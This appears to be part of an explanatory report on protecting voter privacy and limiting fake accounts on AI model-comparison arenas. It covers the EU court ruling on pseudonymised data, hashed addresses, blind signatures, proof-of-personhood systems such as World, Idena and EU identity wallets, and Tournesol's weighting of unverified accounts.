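The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about people who can be identified. Replacing names with codes doesn't automatically take data outside the law. In September 2025, the EU's highest court considered whether it ever does (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

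The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes before sending comments to a third party. Only the board could link the codes back to people, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

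The EU Court of Justice ruled that coded data may be personal data for one organisation and not for another. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) adds that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, and that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

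If the same reasoning applies to an arena, its votes remain personal data for the arena as long as it can connect them to accounts. A researcher who receives only coded votes, with no prompts, may be unable to identify anyone, and the data might then not be personal for that researcher. But a researcher who receives forty prompts under one code may be able to identify the person who wrote them, using current AI agents. In either case, the arena still has to inform visitors about the sharing, even if recipients will see only codes.

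EU governments are also discussing changes to the GDPR, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

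### Hashing a network address

Music Arena recognises returning visitors without asking them to log in (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025).

1. A visitor's browser connects from a network address, such as 203.0.113.7.
2. The server adds a secret string of characters, known as a salt, to the address.
3. It puts the result through a one-way hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length and is impractical to run backwards.
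4. It stores the code with the visitor's votes and does not store the address.

An address produces the same code each time, so researchers can link its votes. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of this common type, so without the secret, anyone could hash them all on an ordinary computer and look up which one produced a given code. Whoever holds the secret can still do this, so visitors have to trust the site to protect it.

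Kim and colleagues call the codes user identifiers, but they stand for addresses. If three housemates vote through one home router, they share a code. A fourth person, who lives elsewhere and votes from home, a train and a hotel, gets three codes. Researchers would count four people and four codes and might conclude that the method works, although no code contains the complete votes of exactly one person.

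A site that requires a login can hash the account ID instead of the IP address. Housemates are then counted separately and a traveller is counted only once, though a person with two accounts still counts twice. Hashing also doesn't remove identifying details from the prompts. Music Arena asks visitors to agree not to enter private information, which is easier when requesting a folk song than when asking about a rash, since the medical question itself reveals something private.

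### New codes for each release

A site can limit how long outsiders can follow a voter by using a different secret to generate the voter codes for each data release. A voter might be 51d in the June data and c08 in July, and nobody without the secrets could tell from the codes that they belong to the same person. Researchers could still calculate error bars or test a reward model on new people within the June data, but they couldn't see whether a voter's taste had changed by December.

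Pham and colleagues' results suggest that an outsider could still link some voters across releases by what they write about. A site can reduce this risk by publishing codes and text in separate files. Arena's releases already resemble this arrangement, since its long vote log contains no text. The lack of text frustrates researchers who want to know why voters changed, but it also prevents a stranger from simply reading a year of somebody's prompts. The separation would fail if both files covered the same battles and gave exact times, since an outsider could use the times to join them.

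The operator can keep names and email addresses in one database and votes in another, and restrict who may connect them. A thief who stole only the votes would have codes and prompts, but no list of names. The operator could still connect the two, so the separation protects voters from outsiders and curious employees more than from the operator or a court that orders it to hand over the records.

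### Proving that someone is one person

Proof of personhood tries to spare people from having to trust each site with their identity. Designs differ, but the strongest works roughly like this.

1. A person visits an issuer, such as a government agency, and shows that they are a real person who has not enrolled before.
2. The person's phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
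3. When the person first visits an arena, the arena sends a random challenge. The phone combines the secret number with the arena's name to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code came from a certified number without revealing the number.
4. The arena checks the proof and stores the code. On a later visit the phone produces a new proof but the same code, so the arena recognises the voter.
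5. On another site the phone produces a different code, because the site's name is different. The two sites cannot match their records by comparing codes.

Each proof answers a single challenge, so a copy can't be used again. The arena can limit how many votes it accepts under a code, or block the code if its owner cheats, without knowing who the owner is. If the phone also includes the month in the calculation, the voter gets a new code every month, and the arena can enforce a monthly limit without building up a long history of anyone's votes.

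However, the method doesn't hide what people write, so the prompts linked to one code can together reveal who wrote them, no matter how carefully the issuer protected that person's name.

### How can an issuer sign something it can't see?

Many of these systems use blind signatures. *Cryptographically verifiable anonymous voting using pan-european e-id's* (Preziosi and Berbecaru, 2016) describes how an early European project planned to use them in anonymous surveys and elections. The system checks that someone is entitled to vote, signs one ballot ticket for them without seeing it, and later accepts the signed ticket without knowing who sent it.

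The arithmetic is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose the voter's ticket is 5, and the issuer has published the numbers 3 and 33 but keeps 7 secret.

- The voter picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the power of 3, which gives 8. Multiplying by the ticket gives 40, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is 7. The voter sends this 7 to the issuer.
- The issuer raises it to its secret power of 7 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. It sends back the result, 28.
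- The voter divides 28 by the random number 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on the original ticket.

Anyone can check the signature using the published numbers, 3 and 33. Raising 14 to the power of 3 gives 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer never saw the 5 or the 14, so it can't tell whose ticket this is when somebody uses it. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

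Preziosi and Berbecaru found that the project's demonstration software produced its random numbers from details of the voter's browser and a generator that often depends on the time of day, so the survey's operator could have guessed the numbers and identified the voters. Timing can also expose people. If the issuer signs only one ticket at 10:02 and a vote arrives at 10:03, the connection is obvious. The project therefore planned to pass votes through several relays and deliver them at random times after voting had closed. An arena that wants to show visitors the models' names as soon as they vote couldn't delay votes for that long.

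### Tournesol's limit on unverified accounts

Tournesol, the volunteer project that ranks YouTube videos, wanted to confirm that each contributor was one person but found no reliable way to do so for everyone. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe a compromise based on email addresses. The project keeps a list of institutions, such as universities and the World Health Organization, whose addresses it considers hard to obtain in bulk. Someone with such an address counts as verified. Gmail addresses don't qualify, because one person can open many of them.

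Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this shuts out most potential contributors and doesn't rule out fake accounts. They also describe a way for members to vouch for each other, which could admit more people but would have to withstand the chains of false vouching that Douceur warned about.

*Solidago* (2022), which describes the project's later scoring system, gives unverified accounts some influence but limits their combined weight. For each video, the extra weight that the system may give to accounts beyond what their trust scores justify is

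2 + 0.1 × the total trust of the people who compared the video

Suppose ten fully trusted people, with a trust of 1 each, have compared a video, so the extra weight is 3. If six unverified accounts with no trust also compare it, each gets a weight of 0.5. If an attacker then adds 294 fake accounts, all 300 unverified accounts get 0.01 each and their total is still 3 out of 13, so creating more accounts gains the attacker almost nothing.

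But the attack also reduces the combined weight of the six honest newcomers from 3 to 0.06. The limit is weak on obscure videos too, because when no trusted person has compared a video, unverified accounts share a weight of 2 and decide its score by themselves.

If an arena copied the formula and collected thousands of trusted votes, the unverified share would approach 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%, no matter how many honest people voted without an account. The ranking would mostly reflect the preferences of verified voters, which is the same bias that a compulsory login can cause.

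Tournesol also lets people keep their ratings of a video private, because some opinions are dangerous to make public. In *Solidago*, private ratings count half as much as public ones. Contributors can therefore protect themselves from other users if they give up some influence, though the site's server still holds their ratings.

### Iris scans and rented identities

World, formerly called Worldcoin, verifies people by scanning their irises with its own device. Users can then prove to a site that they have enrolled, and the site receives a code that differs by context, much as in the steps above. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people. An iris is harder to duplicate than a phone number, but people have to trust a private company and its devices with something they can't change if it leaks.

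Idena had everyone solve puzzles at the same time. This answers Douceur's objection that one attacker can pass any number of tests in a row, since a person can take only one test at a time. But the accounts didn't stay independent afterwards. Porcelli cites research by Ohlhaver and colleagues, who found that organisers had gathered many participants into hidden pools and, at best, paid them for access to their accounts. At least about 40% of Idena accounts were controlled by 23 organisations or individuals by May 2022.

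Arenas could fail the same way Idena did, because each of those accounts could have belonged to a different human who had passed the test. The same weakness lets annotators rent out their accounts on paid platforms. A site that receives only valid proofs can't detect that one buyer controls a hundred of them.

Proof of personhood can still make cheating more expensive. The 900 accounts needed for the attack in the earlier example would cost $234 if phone-verified accounts sold for 26 cents each. If people charged $25 to lend an identity, the attacker would pay $22,500. The $25 figure is a guess, and Idena's participants may have accepted much less.

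### A credential from an EU identity wallet

The *Clear Human Web* proposal would rely on governments instead of a company or a puzzle. By December 2026, EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official identity data. Under Porcelli's plan, a person shows the wallet to one approved issuer, which gives the person's browser a limited number of blind-signed tokens. The browser uses up one token each time it starts a session on a participating site.

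The token shows the site that a trusted issuer has checked a person, and the issuer can't recognise the token later, even if the site shares it. Two visits by the same person look unrelated, except for the network address and other traces that browsing already leaves. This suits a news site that wants to keep out unidentified bots, but is less suitable for an arena, which needs to recognise returning voters to limit their votes or exclude cheats.

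Porcelli acknowledges that voting needs a separate code for each site, as in the steps above. Today's wallets can't provide the proof this requires. They also allow a person to use several pseudonyms with the same issuer, so the limit on tokens applies to each pseudonym rather than each person.

Suppose an issuer gives each pseudonym 100 tokens a month, and an arena requires one token per session and accepts 50 actions per session. The 45,000 interactions in the earlier attack would take 900 tokens, which one person could get in a month by enrolling under nine pseudonyms. The system would therefore not yet count each person once. If the missing technology became available and each person had one code per site, the attacker would have to recruit other people.

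The table compares these systems with the simpler methods.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Who cannot take part fully | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed network address | The site, which holds the secret | People who share an address, if the site limits votes per address | Anyone who changes address |
| Login with separate codes | The site and the login provider | People without an accepted account | One person with several accounts |
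| Tournesol's email list | Institutions that issue addresses, and the people who choose them | Contributors with ordinary addresses | One person with several trusted addresses, or a hacked institution |
| World | The company and its scanning devices | People who can't reach a scanner or don't want a scan | Lending or renting a verified identity |
| Idena | The design of the test, and the software that runs it | People who can't attend at the set time or solve the puzzles | Organisers who pay for access to accounts |
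| Clear Human Web | The issuer and the government behind the wallet | People without an EU wallet or a suitable device | Renting, programs that act for a person and, for now, multiple pseudonyms |

A government could also stop someone from getting new tokens by cancelling their identity data. Any tokens they already held would expire at the end of the current period. For someone who wants to criticise their government in an arena prompt, this may be a worse risk than logging in with Google.

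### What did users want from these credentials?

For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people about how they would like to prove that they are real and unique. Many of their preferences concerned who the issuer would be and what it would collect. Participants compared government issuers with private companies, and in-person enrolment with online. They often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints.

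Participants were sceptical of the new credentials, partly because they didn't know the risks. They also saw benefits, such as fairer access to games and paid surveys for genuine users. Their suggestions included government supervision of issuers, credentials that expire, and repeated biometric checks that the right person is still using the credential.

Repeated checks would make renting harder, because the owner would have to be available for each one. But everyone else would also have to submit a face scan each time, and the checks still wouldn't show who voted between them. There were too few interviews to estimate how many people would accept this. Participants' standards varied between services such as banking and health care, so someone who would scan their face to open a bank account might refuse to do it to compare two chatbots.
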